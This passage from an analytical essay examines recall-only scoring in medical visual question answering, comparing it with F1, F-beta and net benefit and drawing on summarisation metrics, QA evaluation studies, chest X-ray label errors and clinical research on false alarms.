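Zhang and colleagues report both recall and F1, so the formula can be checked against their scores. They tested LLaVA-Med on its own and with CCD. On its own, LLaVA-Med had an overall recall of 26.17%, which, by the formula, gives an F1 of 41.48%. The published F1 is 41.49%, a difference that rounding can explain. The scores with CCD follow.

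| Question type, LLaVA-Med with CCD | Printed recall | 2R/(1 + R) | Printed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | 27.52 | 43.16 | 43.16 |
| Presence | 67.94 | 80.91 | 80.91 |
| View | 26.04 | 41.32 | 41.15 |
| Location | 5.40 | 10.25 | 10.23 |
| Level | 2.06 | 4.04 | 3.92 |
| Type | 5.36 | 10.17 | 10.14 |
| Overall | 29.12 | 45.11 | 45.11 |

The third column is calculated from the published recall figures; Zhang and colleagues don't report it. It agrees with the printed F1 to two decimal places for abnormality, presence and the overall score. The figures for view and level differ by 0.17 and 0.12 points, too much to be rounding, and the paper doesn't explain why. For LLaVA-Med without CCD, the formula exactly reproduces the printed F1 for location, level and type.

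The overall score is the best test because its recall, 29.12%, is high enough for precision to affect F1 substantially. When recall is as low as 2%, F1 hardly depends on precision. If half of the model's claims had been false positives, the overall F1 would have been 36.8% instead of 45.11%.

With CCD, overall recall rose by 2.95 points. The F1 column shows the same improvement as 3.62 points because its scale is different. The formula makes differences between systems look larger when recall is below about 41% and smaller when it is above that.

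The F1 label could also mislead anyone who compares the result with an ordinary F1 from another paper. For a given recall R, the highest possible F1 is 2R/(1 + R), reached only when every claim is correct. The 45.11% is therefore an upper limit on the ordinary F1 of LLaVA-Med with CCD. If its precision were 20%, for example, its ordinary F1 would be 23.7%.

A fixed paragraph listing every label in the dataset would score 100% for both recall and F1 on all six question types. LLaVA-Med with CCD included the reference label for location only about one time in 20, so LLaVA-Med was clearly not exploiting the scoring rule.

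The rule still affects which parts of CCD can improve the score. Both of CCD's stages use a separate image classifier that estimates the probability of 14 conditions. In the first stage, a list of the conditions rated likely steers the model towards mentioning them, which is meant to reduce missed findings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may increase false positives, so the second stage uses the classifier's probabilities to hold back findings that the image doesn't support. The question-answering score can rise when the first stage adds a correct finding, but it doesn't fall when that stage adds a false one or rise when the second stage prevents one.

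Their experiments on writing reports show why it matters whether a score penalizes extra claims. They varied the strength of the first stage from 0 to 1 and found that full strength produced verbose reports with more symptom labels than necessary. RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings in two reports and the relations between those findings, was highest at 0.5 (19.01) and lower at full strength (18.45). Another F1 score, based on five common findings, kept rising, from 27.05 to 33.54.

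Zhang and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise between clinical accuracy and natural wording. So the best setting can differ even between measures that count false positives, but with a recall-only score, the researchers would have had no reason to avoid the surplus labels.

### How summarisation researchers kept recall in check

Researchers in automatic summarisation have used recall for two decades, and they dealt with the same incentive by limiting summary length. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced measures that compare a computer-written summary with human-written ones. The basic measure, ROUGE-N, is the share of N-word sequences in the human summaries that also appear in the computer's summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, so it is very close to token recall.

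Some of Lin's other measures combine precision and recall. However, the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), summarisation evaluations sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, weighted recall so heavily in them that precision had no effect.

This was reasonable because systems in the DUC evaluations had to write summaries of a set size. Lin's data came from tasks with targets of about 10, 50, 100, 200 or 400 words. *LexRank* (2011), a paper on choosing the most central sentences in a set of documents, describes ROUGE as a recall-based metric for fixed-length summaries and notes that a fair evaluation needs a length limit. Its summaries were 665 bytes long, as the DUC 2004 rules specified. *SumRecom* (2024) still limits summaries to 75 words when it reports ROUGE recall, to avoid bias.

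A limit works because each extra word takes the place of another. In the 12-finding example, a model that may name only two findings can't add a guess without dropping a better one, so it should name the two most likely. When an answer has exactly as many claims (C) as the reference (N), precision, recall and F1 all equal TP/N, so recall reflects false positives without counting them directly.

In *Extractive Summarization*, Verma and Lee (2017) removed the length limit and scored each full news article as a summary of itself. Against human summaries of 100 words, the articles had an average ROUGE-1 recall of 90.9% on the DUC 2001 data and 90.7% on the 2002 data. Verma and Lee wanted to find the highest score that any system could reach by copying sentences, and they estimated that the best such systems achieved about 54% of it. On recall alone, the full articles would have outscored all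 of these systems. Submitting a full article is like naming all 12 findings, and Verma and Lee note that the precision of such a summary would be very low.

The unit of matching also made a large difference in their results. On the 2002 data, the articles contained 91% of the reference's single words but only 56% of its two-word sequences and 27% of its four-word sequences. Removing common words such as "the" lowered the single-word figure only to 89%. Longer sequences are harder to match without saying the same thing in the same way, but this offers little protection in medical VQA because so many reference answers are only a word or two long.

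Length became a problem for summarisation again when neural systems stopped producing summaries of a common target length. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found that even ROUGE F1 was not ideal for comparing systems whose summaries differ in average length, because it doesn't change with length in a simple way. They proposed dividing a system's F1 by that of a random system whose summaries have the same average length.

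*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) reports that ROUGE F1 favours longer summaries of single sentences, and compares only models whose outputs have similar lengths. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) limits its comparisons to items whose human-written summary has 95 to 105 words, partly because longer texts can inflate the scores.

Applying the random baseline to the 12-finding example means dividing each answer's recall by the expected recall of a random list of the same length. This gives 6 for "atelectasis", 6 for the two correct findings, 2 for the hedged answer and 1 for all 12. A score of 1 is no better than chance, so naming everything no longer scores well. But naming one correct finding now scores as well as naming both, because dividing recall by length in this way gives a multiple of precision.

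Longer answers aren't always worse, so a correction for length can penalize them too much. In a small human evaluation by Sun and colleagues, people preferred short summaries when judging verbosity but rated longer ones higher for overall quality.

The recall definitions that Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use for medical VQA include no length limit. Adding one would be harder than it was for news summaries, because the reference may have one finding or several. A limit of three findings would let a model offer three guesses when the reference has only one, while a limit of one would cut off part of a correct answer when the reference has two. Setting a separate limit for each question would solve this, but it would also tell the model how many findings to look for.

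## The practical reasons for leaving false positives out

Recall-only scoring rewards guessing, but the usual alternatives, exact match and word-level F1, mark down correct answers for being written as full sentences. Ignoring false positives avoids this, and it also does not penalize true findings that are missing from the reference. Both reasons apply even if a missed finding does no more clinical harm than a false one.

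### How wordiness lowers F1

Under word-level F1, the score of a correct answer depends on its length. If an answer of L words contains all N words of the reference, its recall is 100%, its precision is N/L, and

F1 = 2N / (L + N)

With a one-word reference, which is typical in VQA-RAD, the F1 of a correct answer of L words is 2/(L + 1). If the reference is "CT", the answer "CT" gets 100%, but "This is a CT scan of the abdomen" gets 22%. The earlier chest X-ray description, which matched "right upper lobe" by accident and never mentioned a lesion, also got 22%. A correct answer of 19 words gets 10%.

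An experiment with text questions suggests how much this can matter across a whole test. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini long personal conversations and questions about them from the LoCoMo test set. They changed only the prompt that told the model how to answer. Average F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another, and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers.

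They attribute the whole 34-point difference in F1 between prompts to wordiness. They give only F1 for this comparison, so some of the prompts may also have produced better answers. Even so, the difference is large. When the same researchers compared ten memory set-ups on LoCoMo, using another model and an LLM judge, the scores ranged from 45.0% to 66.5%, a smaller spread than changing the prompt produced in F1.

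This is a good reason not to penalize extra words, but a much weaker reason not to penalize extra claims. In one of Chen, Gu and colleagues' examples, the reference is "Sweden" and the answer "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of 40%. The answer has three extra words but no extra claim, so a scorer that counted claims would give it full precision.

Wordiness is therefore a reason to prefer token recall to token F1, but it gives little reason to prefer label recall, which already counts findings instead of words. "There is evidence of opacity in the left lung" names one finding, so if opacity is on the list, a penalty for unlisted findings would not lower the answer's score.

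### How well recall agrees with human markers

The best evidence for recall comes from a study of text-based question answering, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023). It tested Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on questions from three datasets: Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches; HotpotQA, whose questions need two Wikipedia passages; and TopiOCQA, whose questions come from conversations. The models received passages that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia.

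For the human evaluation, the researchers took 100 questions from each dataset and collected every model's answer to each question, 1,200 answers in all. They chose only questions for which the search had found the right passage, so that any mistake came from the model. Two graduate students marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 92% of the answers, and a third student marked the rest.

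The students judged 961 answers correct and 239 incorrect. The table compares four automatic measures with the students' judgements. The last column gives a rank correlation, which is higher when a measure more consistently scores correct answers above incorrect ones.

| Measure | Mean score, correct answers | Mean score, incorrect answers | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
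| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Exact match credited only 22% of the correct answers. Recall had the highest correlation of any word-matching measure, with whole-phrase containment second (0.53) and word-level precision lower (0.44). Recall also did better than BEM (0.54) and BERTScore (0.32), which use a language model to compare meanings. Only the LLM judges did better than recall, but Adlakha and colleagues preferred recall for large tests because the judges were expensive and possibly biased.

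In one analysis of why F1 fails, about 61% of the correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less were simply more elaborate than the reference. For example, Alpaca answered a question about a composer's theatre with a full sentence that included the reference, "Ars Nova Theater". Recall eliminates this kind of error because it doesn't penalize the extra words.

The paper gives 39% both as the share of correct answers that reached an F1 of 0.5 and as the share wrongly rejected for falling below it. Only the first can be right, because the median F1 of the correct answers was 0.33, so at least half of them scored below 0.5. The share wrongly rejected must be about 61%.

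The choice of measure changed which models looked best. On Natural Questions, FiD, an older type of model fine-tuned for the dataset, had an F1 of 53.9% and a recall of 54.5%. Llama-2 had an F1 of 9.8% and a recall of 59.3%. FiD's two scores were almost the same because it had learned to write short answers in the style of the references. F1 made Llama-2 look much worse than FiD, although Llama-2 may have been slightly better at the task.

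### What the human markers did not count

Some of this support for recall is weaker than it looks, because the models are old, the questions involve no images, and 80% of the answers were correct. Incorrect answers scored an average of 0.23 on recall, more than twice their average on F1, and this matters more when a model is often wrong.

Given the averages in the table, a model that is right 80% of the time would have a mean recall of about 73%, and one that is right 30% of the time would have about 42%. Recall would overstate accuracy for models that are right less than about 61% of the time and understate it for models above that level. LLaVA-Med's recall of 38.0% on PathVQA would correspond to an accuracy of 24%, although these averages may not carry over to medical images.

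Adlakha and colleagues also acknowledge the problem of negated answers, but point out that question-answering models usually give affirmative answers, which is less reassuring for chest X-rays.

The study's most important limit is how it defines a correct answer. If a model says that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and adds the city's population, the markers judge only the part about the capital. This favors recall, which also ignores extra material. Recall was fairly good at detecting whether a response contained the right answer, but the results can't show that the rest of the response was harmless, because the markers did not assess it at that stage.

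Adlakha and colleagues proposed a second measure, K-Precision (K for knowledge), which is the share of the words in a response that appear in the passage the model received. One model's response gave the band One Direction's origin as London, which was in the passage, and also Mullingar, which was true but not in the passage. The second claim lowers K-Precision but leaves recall unchanged.

To check K-Precision, researchers gave the models the right passage and had people judge whether it supported the whole response. After they removed cases with unsuitable passages, 544 responses remained. The passage fully supported 85.3% of them, partly supported 9% and did not support 5.7%. K-Precision, which like recall is a rough measure, had a correlation of 0.50 with these judgements, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.

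The two measures often favoured different models.

| Dataset | Highest recall | K-Precision of that model | Highest K-Precision | Recall of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama-2, 59.3% | 69.4% | Flan-T5, 94.0% | 54.0% |
| HotpotQA | Flan-T5, 71.3% | 92.1% | Flan-T5, 92.1% | 71.3% |
| TopiOCQA | GPT-3.5, 67.4% | 69.6% | Flan-T5, 86.4% | 52.5% |

The table covers the four models in the human study and leaves out FiD. On two of the three datasets, the model with the highest recall was far behind on K-Precision. The comparison is imperfect because the models had retrieved passages for the recall test and the correct passage for the K-Precision test. Still, the recall column alone doesn't show that Llama-2 added much more unsupported wording than Flan-T5 on Natural Questions.

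Adlakha and colleagues urge researchers to "move away from reporting a single overall score", so a medical evaluation that reports only recall follows just half of their proposal. The other half, a second measure that compares the answer with a passage, is harder to adopt because a question about an image usually comes without a passage. That is a good reason to use a different second measure or to admit that there is none, but recall still doesn't measure the whole answer.

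### True findings that are missing from the reference

An answer can also include correct information that the reference leaves out. In Natural Questions, some questions ask for a list, such as the states in the north-eastern US, but each reference answer has only one item. A model that answers "Vermont and Maine" then loses precision for naming a correct state that the reference omits.

Software extracts many of the labels in chest X-ray datasets from radiologists' reports, which is another source of omissions. Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024), in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models*, measured how much such software misses. They built MAPLEZ, which labels reports with a language model, and compared it with several other programs, including the rule-based one behind Medical-Diff-VQA, another question-answering dataset built from MIMIC-CXR.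 For the reference standard, an image analysis researcher supervised by a radiologist labelled 350 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand.

The rule-based labels did well at recording which findings were present, with an average F1 of 0.896 against 0.936 for MAPLEZ, but results differed widely between findings. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall, with findings that the radiologist was unsure about treated as present.

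| Finding | Reports with the finding | Labels missed | Labels wrongly added | Share of unlabelled reports that have the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 104 | 1 | 10 | 0.4% |
| Consolidation | 90 | 11 | 18 | 4% |
| Edema | 111 | 22 | 11 | 9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 132 | 51 | 1 | 19% |

The rules missed cardiomegaly in 51 of 132 reports. If these labels were the reference, a model that correctly recognised an enlarged heart in those 51 cases would get 51 false positives, while a model that missed all of them would get none. The strongest practical argument for ignoring unlisted claims is that penalising them strictly could easily give the better model the lower score and would give developers an incentive to make models omit whatever the labelling software omits.

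Locations are a bigger problem. When every program agreed with the hand labels that a finding was present, the rule-based labels had an F1 of 0.558 for its location, compared with 0.842 for MAPLEZ. The rules did not recognise several common terms, such as "perihilar" (near the root of the lung) and "lateral", so a model could use the radiologist's word for the location and still make a claim that isn't in the reference.

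Even a perfect copy of the report would be an incomplete reference, because radiologists disagree about what an image shows, and one leaves out some findings that another would have included. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues took 109 X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled and compared individual radiologists with the majority of three others. The overall F1 was 0.664, and for edema it was only 0.219.

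These figures don't apply directly to Medical-CXR-VQA, the dataset on which Zhang and colleagues used label recall. A language model extracted its labels. MAPLEZ missed cardiomegaly in 11 reports instead of 51, which suggests that using a language model can reduce omissions considerably. But radiologists who reviewed Medical-CXR-VQA found errors there too.

### How large a penalty incomplete references allow

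If a false claim should lower the score by one point and a true claim should not lower it, and a share q of a model's unlisted claims are true, then the average unlisted claim should lower the score by 1 − q points. A penalty of zero is right only if every unlisted claim is true (q = 1).

The value of q depends on both the finding and the model. For example, a model might name a finding in 80% of the cases where it is present and 10% of the cases where it is absent. With the labels in the table, about 65% of its unlisted cardiomegaly claims would be true, so the average penalty should be about a third of a point. Only 3% of its unlisted atelectasis claims would be true, so the penalty there should be nearly a full point. Ignoring both kinds of claim treats the reliable atelectasis label like the unreliable cardiomegaly label.

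Faulty references also affect recall. The rules wrongly added consolidation to 18 reports, so about one in five consolidation labels was wrong. In those cases, a model gets a false negative for correctly omitting consolidation and full credit for hallucinating it. If label errors justified ignoring false positives, they would also be a reason to distrust the counts of true positives and false negatives. Evaluators usually accept some error in recall, and they could accept some in precision if they reported precision separately and estimated how many unlisted claims were true.

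A scorer can also distinguish between a finding that the report doesn't mention and one that it rules out. In the 350 hand-labelled reports, radiologists ruled out pneumothorax in 206 and did not mention it in 126. If a model claims a pneumothorax in one of the 206, the scorer can count it as a false positive even if the reference list is incomplete, because the radiologist looked for a pneumothorax and reported none. The radiologist could be wrong, but that is also true of every finding on the reference list.

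This check would work better for some findings than for others. Radiologists ruled out a fracture in only 39 of the reports and left fractures unmentioned in 282, so someone would have to look at the image to check most unlisted fracture claims. An evaluator could penalise claims that the report contradicts and separately count those it doesn't mention. Medical-CXR-VQA already provides some of the necessary information because it records absent diseases.

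The remaining reason for not penalising extra claims, and the one Zhang and colleagues give, is that they are hard to recognise. This is a real obstacle for free text in general, since an answer can mention anything, but a smaller one for common chest findings. CheXbert, the program that Zhang and colleagues use to score whole reports, had an F1 of 0.939 for the presence of findings in the 350 reports that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues labelled by hand. It may do worse on short answers, and it covers only 14 conditions, so it would miss many false claims about location, severity or rarer diseases. An evaluator could still count the false claims it recognises.

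## The clinical argument for putting missed findings first

Ignoring false positives could make sense if missed findings did far more harm than false ones. Zhang and colleagues use this argument when they write that their rule serves the goal of not missing critical findings. The argument is sound for some findings, such as a bleed in the brain, but it supports a small penalty for false positives rather than none. Also, four of the six question types in Medical-CXR-VQA don't ask whether a finding is present.

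### Why a missed finding can be worse than a false alarm

In a tension pneumothorax, air builds up under pressure around a lung and can stop the heart from filling. Doctors can treat it quickly by letting the air out, but if a model misses it and nobody else notices, the patient may die. If a model reports one that isn't there, a radiologist can look at the X-ray again and dismiss the finding, usually after a short delay.

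Hospitals already treat a few findings this way. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022), guidance for UK hospitals, defines critical findings as those that may cause immediate or acute harm. Its list includes tension pneumothorax and bleeding in the brain or spine. Under the guidance, if a patient needs immediate treatment, someone should speak to the referring doctor as well as sending an electronic alert.

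American rules are similar. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences policy *Communication of Critical Imaging Results* (2023) requires verbal notice of any new brain bleed, and of a pneumothorax that is unsuspected or under tension. *Develop a process for communicating results based on criticality*, advice to doctors from the insurer ProAssurance, summarises a scheme from an American College of Radiology working group. The scheme calls for direct contact within minutes for a brain bleed and contact within hours for pneumonia.

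The UK guidance followed an investigation into the care of a patient whose chest X-ray showed lung cancer. Several clinical teams failed to report the cancer and act on it promptly, and the patient was diagnosed late and had a poor outcome. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm. The estimate covers all diagnostic errors, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from missed findings on scans, but it supports giving some conditions priority.

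A model that misses a finding can also make a doctor less likely to see it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the medical term for recall, the share of real cases found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that an AI that misses a finding can be worse than no AI.

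Radiologists tend to put missed findings first. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists with software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. The radiologists overwhelmingly agreed that high sensitivity mattered far more than avoiding false alarms, which they said human readers should rule out.

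*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, makes a similar case for brain bleeds. It estimates that 40–50% of AI alerts would be false among unselected emergency patients, yet calls this "clinically manageable". The alerts direct radiologists to a smaller group of scans that need urgent review, and no one treats a patient based on an alert alone.

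This is a good argument for tolerating many false alarms, but only if the alerts narrow the search. A system that reported a bleed on every scan would never miss one, but radiologists would still have to read the same scans in the same order. Recall-only scoring would give that system full marks for finding bleeds.

The argument also depends on having someone qualified to check the answer. The intended users of medical VQA include patients and students as well as doctors. A patient at home who reads that an X-ray may show a pneumothorax can't rule it out by looking at the image again.

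### How well readers filter out false alarms

Kim and colleagues found that experience matters. Each radiologist read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The radiologists rated how likely an aneurysm was in each artery segment and recommended any follow-up.

| Readers | False marks rated "certainly not present", without AI | With AI | Follow-up MRIs recommended for false marks, without AI | With AI |
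|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

The very experienced readers coped well with the false marks, as the clinical argument assumes. The inexperienced readers, trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology experience, became much more suspicious of healthy arteries and recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRIs. Across all nine readers, the change in follow-up recommendations was not statistically significant.

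The software also raised the trainees' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Together, the three of them made 11 more correct detections and recommended 12 more MRIs for false marks. Most people would probably accept that trade, since an MRI is a minor burden compared with a burst aneurysm. The balance would be less favourable in practice, because only about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, so even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than real finds.

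Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. The radiologists' feedback also mentioned the risk that false marks could lead to invasive tests such as catheter angiography, which can cause complications. But readers recommended almost the same number of these tests for false marks with AI (seven) as without it (eight).

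Sánchez describes an earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had more striking results. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

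The experiment measured how readily radiologists follow bad advice, not the harm done by false alarms specifically. The advice was also wrong far more often than that of systems in clinical use. Still, the results are a reason to rely less on radiologists' checks as a safeguard. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians also followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays, even after being told that the system was unreliable.

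Written answers may be harder to check than marks on an image. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six written cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal ones.

Sánchez's proposed explanation, which no one has tested directly, is that a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Free-text answers in medical VQA fall somewhere between the two. "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe" gives the reader a place to look, but "there are signs of pneumonia" may not.

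### Reading time and alert fatigue

False alarms also take time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study of brain-bleed software in which radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read falsely flagged scans. The researchers concluded that this might outweigh the benefits in places with many scans and few bleeds. Reading also took 1 minute 5 seconds longer when the software missed a finding, so the two kinds of error added about the same reading time. The case for putting missed findings first therefore has to rest on harm to patients.

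AI assistance can still save time overall. In Kim and colleagues' study, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the software, even though half the scans had false marks.

Radiologists who use such tools every day seem less satisfied. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely using software that detects brain bleeds.

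| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alerts are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |

These are the radiologists' opinions, not measurements of what they did. Only a third agreed that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the software's benefits. But few radiologists were happy with the number of false alerts, even for a condition as dangerous as a brain bleed.

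The low trust in conflicting results could protect patients from false alarms, but it could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a correct result. Del Gaizo and colleagues note that repeated alerts can contribute to alert fatigue, in which clinicians become less responsive to alerts in general. If false alarms cause missed findings in this way, even an evaluator who cares only about misses has a reason to count false positives.

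A system can raise many false alarms and still miss many cases. Sánchez cites an independent test of a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 88% of the system's alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

When systems are otherwise similar, though, higher sensitivity often means more false alarms. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared three brain-bleed detectors in routine use. The one with the highest sensitivity had significantly lower specificity, so it correctly cleared a smaller share of the patients without a bleed. Ranking the three on sensitivity alone would put it first without showing its lower specificity.

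### How cancer screening trials report the trade

The case for putting missed findings first is strong in breast screening, because a missed cancer can be fatal. Researchers in this field still report false alarms alongside detection. In screening, "recall rate" means the share of women whom a programme calls back for further tests, so a high rate is undesirable, unlike high recall in machine learning.

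*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study known as PRAIM, explains that the recall rate matters because false positives can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary, invasive and costly procedures. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results from PRAIM and two other studies. One of these is the Swedish study MASAI, whose results are interim. It is the only one of the three that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support.

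| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 screens, without AI | With AI | Measure of false alarms | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | False-positive rate | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.1 | 6.1 | False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Germany (PRAIM) | 5.7 | 6.7 | Women called back per 1,000 | 38.3 | 37.4 |

The last two columns make it unlikely that the AI found more cancers simply by prompting radiologists to call back more women, which the detection figures alone can't rule out. In the final MASAI results, which Sánchez also reports, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

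These figures also show roughly how many false alarms screening programmes accept. With AI, 28.3% of the women called back in MASAI's interim results had cancer, or about 2.5 false alarms for each cancer found. In PRAIM the share was 17.9%, or about 4.6 false alarms per cancer. Programmes may accept more false alarms to find one additional cancer, because the least suspicious cases they call back are less likely than average to be cancer. The number is still limited, since no programme calls back every woman.

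Even the detection figures don't show directly that patients benefit. Sánchez describes a trial of computer-aided detection in colonoscopy that raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The extra adenomas were mostly small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer. MASAI did count the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

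The more sensitive option can still be preferable when both missed findings and false positives are counted. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models several ways of reading mammograms. Using AI alone gave the greatest health gains and reduced missed cancers from 144 to 85. But it produced 4,097 false positives and raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars, and in the model AI-assisted reading was the better option on economic grounds. Someone who puts missed cancers first could reasonably choose AI alone despite the false positives and added cost.

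### Weighting recall more heavily with F-beta

One way to put missed findings first without ignoring false positives is F-beta, a version of F1 with an adjustable weight. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) credits it to the information scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen. With P for precision and R for recall,

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The Fβ score combines precision and recall, and higher values of β give more weight to recall. Setting β to 1 gives F1. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) points out that only recall counts as β approaches infinity. Recall-only scoring is therefore the extreme case of Fβ, where β is usually set to 0.5, 1 or 2.

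The effect on extra claims follows from the same steps as for F1. Let C again be the number of claims in the answer and N the number of findings in the reference. Then

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / (C + β²N)

One more claim with probability p of being a new match raises the expected score only if

(TP + p) / (C + 1 + β²N) > TP / (C + β²N)

which simplifies to

p > TP / (C + β²N) = F-beta / (1 + β²)

By this rule, when β is 1, a claim is worth including if its probability is more than half the current F1. When β is 2, its probability only has to be more than a fifth of the current F2. Chzhen (2019) proved the corresponding result for classifiers in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*. The best classifier accepts every item whose probability is above F-beta/(1 + β²), where F-beta is the highest score any classifier can reach. Since F-beta can't exceed 100%, the threshold for F2 can't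 exceed 20%.

F2 penalizes wrong guesses much less than F1 does, but some guesses still lower the expected score. In the example with 12 possible findings and two in the reference, a model that correctly names only atelectasis has an F2 of 56%. Adding a second finding raises the expected score only if that finding has more than an 11% chance of being right. A random pick from the other 11 findings has a 9% chance, so it lowers the expected score slightly.

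However, β is an awkward way to express a clinical judgement, because the threshold for including a claim falls when the model's overall score is lower, even though a false alarm does the patient no less harm. At an F2 of 80%, adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being correct is above 16%, which means accepting about five false alarms for one more correct finding. At an F2 of 20%, the threshold is 4%, which means accepting 24.

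### Net benefit and the price of a false alarm

Medical statisticians often use net benefit to compare diagnostic tests, because it states the trade directly. Suppose that missing one finding is as bad as k false alarms. Each correct finding then earns one point and each false alarm costs 1/k points:

Net benefit = (TP − FP/k) / n

where n is the number of patients or, in medical VQA, the number of questions. The fraction 1/k is called the threshold odds. It equals t/(1 − t), where t is the probability at which reporting a finding and leaving it out are equally good choices.

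An extra claim raises expected net benefit if its expected gain, p, is greater than its expected cost, (1 − p)/k. This is the case when

p > 1 / (k + 1)

If one miss is as bad as four false alarms, a model should report a finding when its probability is above 20%. The threshold falls to about 5% if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and to about 1% if it is as bad as 100. Unlike the F-beta threshold, these thresholds don't change with the model's score on other findings.

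Under the clinical argument, a missed finding is k times as bad as a false alarm, with k greater than 1. If a miss loses one point, a false alarm should lose 1/k points, which is above zero for any finite k. Recall-only scoring sets this penalty to zero, so it treats one missed finding as worse than any number of false alarms. Someone who believes that a missed pneumothorax is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should still want a penalty of 0.001 points for each false alarm.

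The 12-finding example shows how the measures differ. The reference is again atelectasis and pleural effusion, and the last two columns give net benefit for this one question.

| Answer | Recall | F2 | Net benefit, one miss = 4 false alarms | Net benefit, one miss = 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 50% | 56% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Atelectasis and pleural effusion | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
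| Atelectasis, pneumonia or edema | 50% | 45% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All 12 | 100% | 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If one miss is worse than ten false alarms, the answer that names everything has a higher net benefit than the incomplete answer that names a single correct finding. This supports the clinical argument. But the correct answer always has a higher net benefit than the full list, whereas recall gives them the same score.

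Net benefit also allows a different k for each finding. An evaluator might decide that a missed pneumothorax is as bad as 50 false ones but a missed atelectasis only as bad as three. A model that gives each a 5% probability should report the pneumothorax, for which the threshold is 2%, and leave out the atelectasis, for which it is 25%. Clinicians would have to choose these numbers, and they would probably disagree. Recall-only scoring avoids the disagreement by ignoring false findings, which is equivalent to setting k to infinity for every finding.

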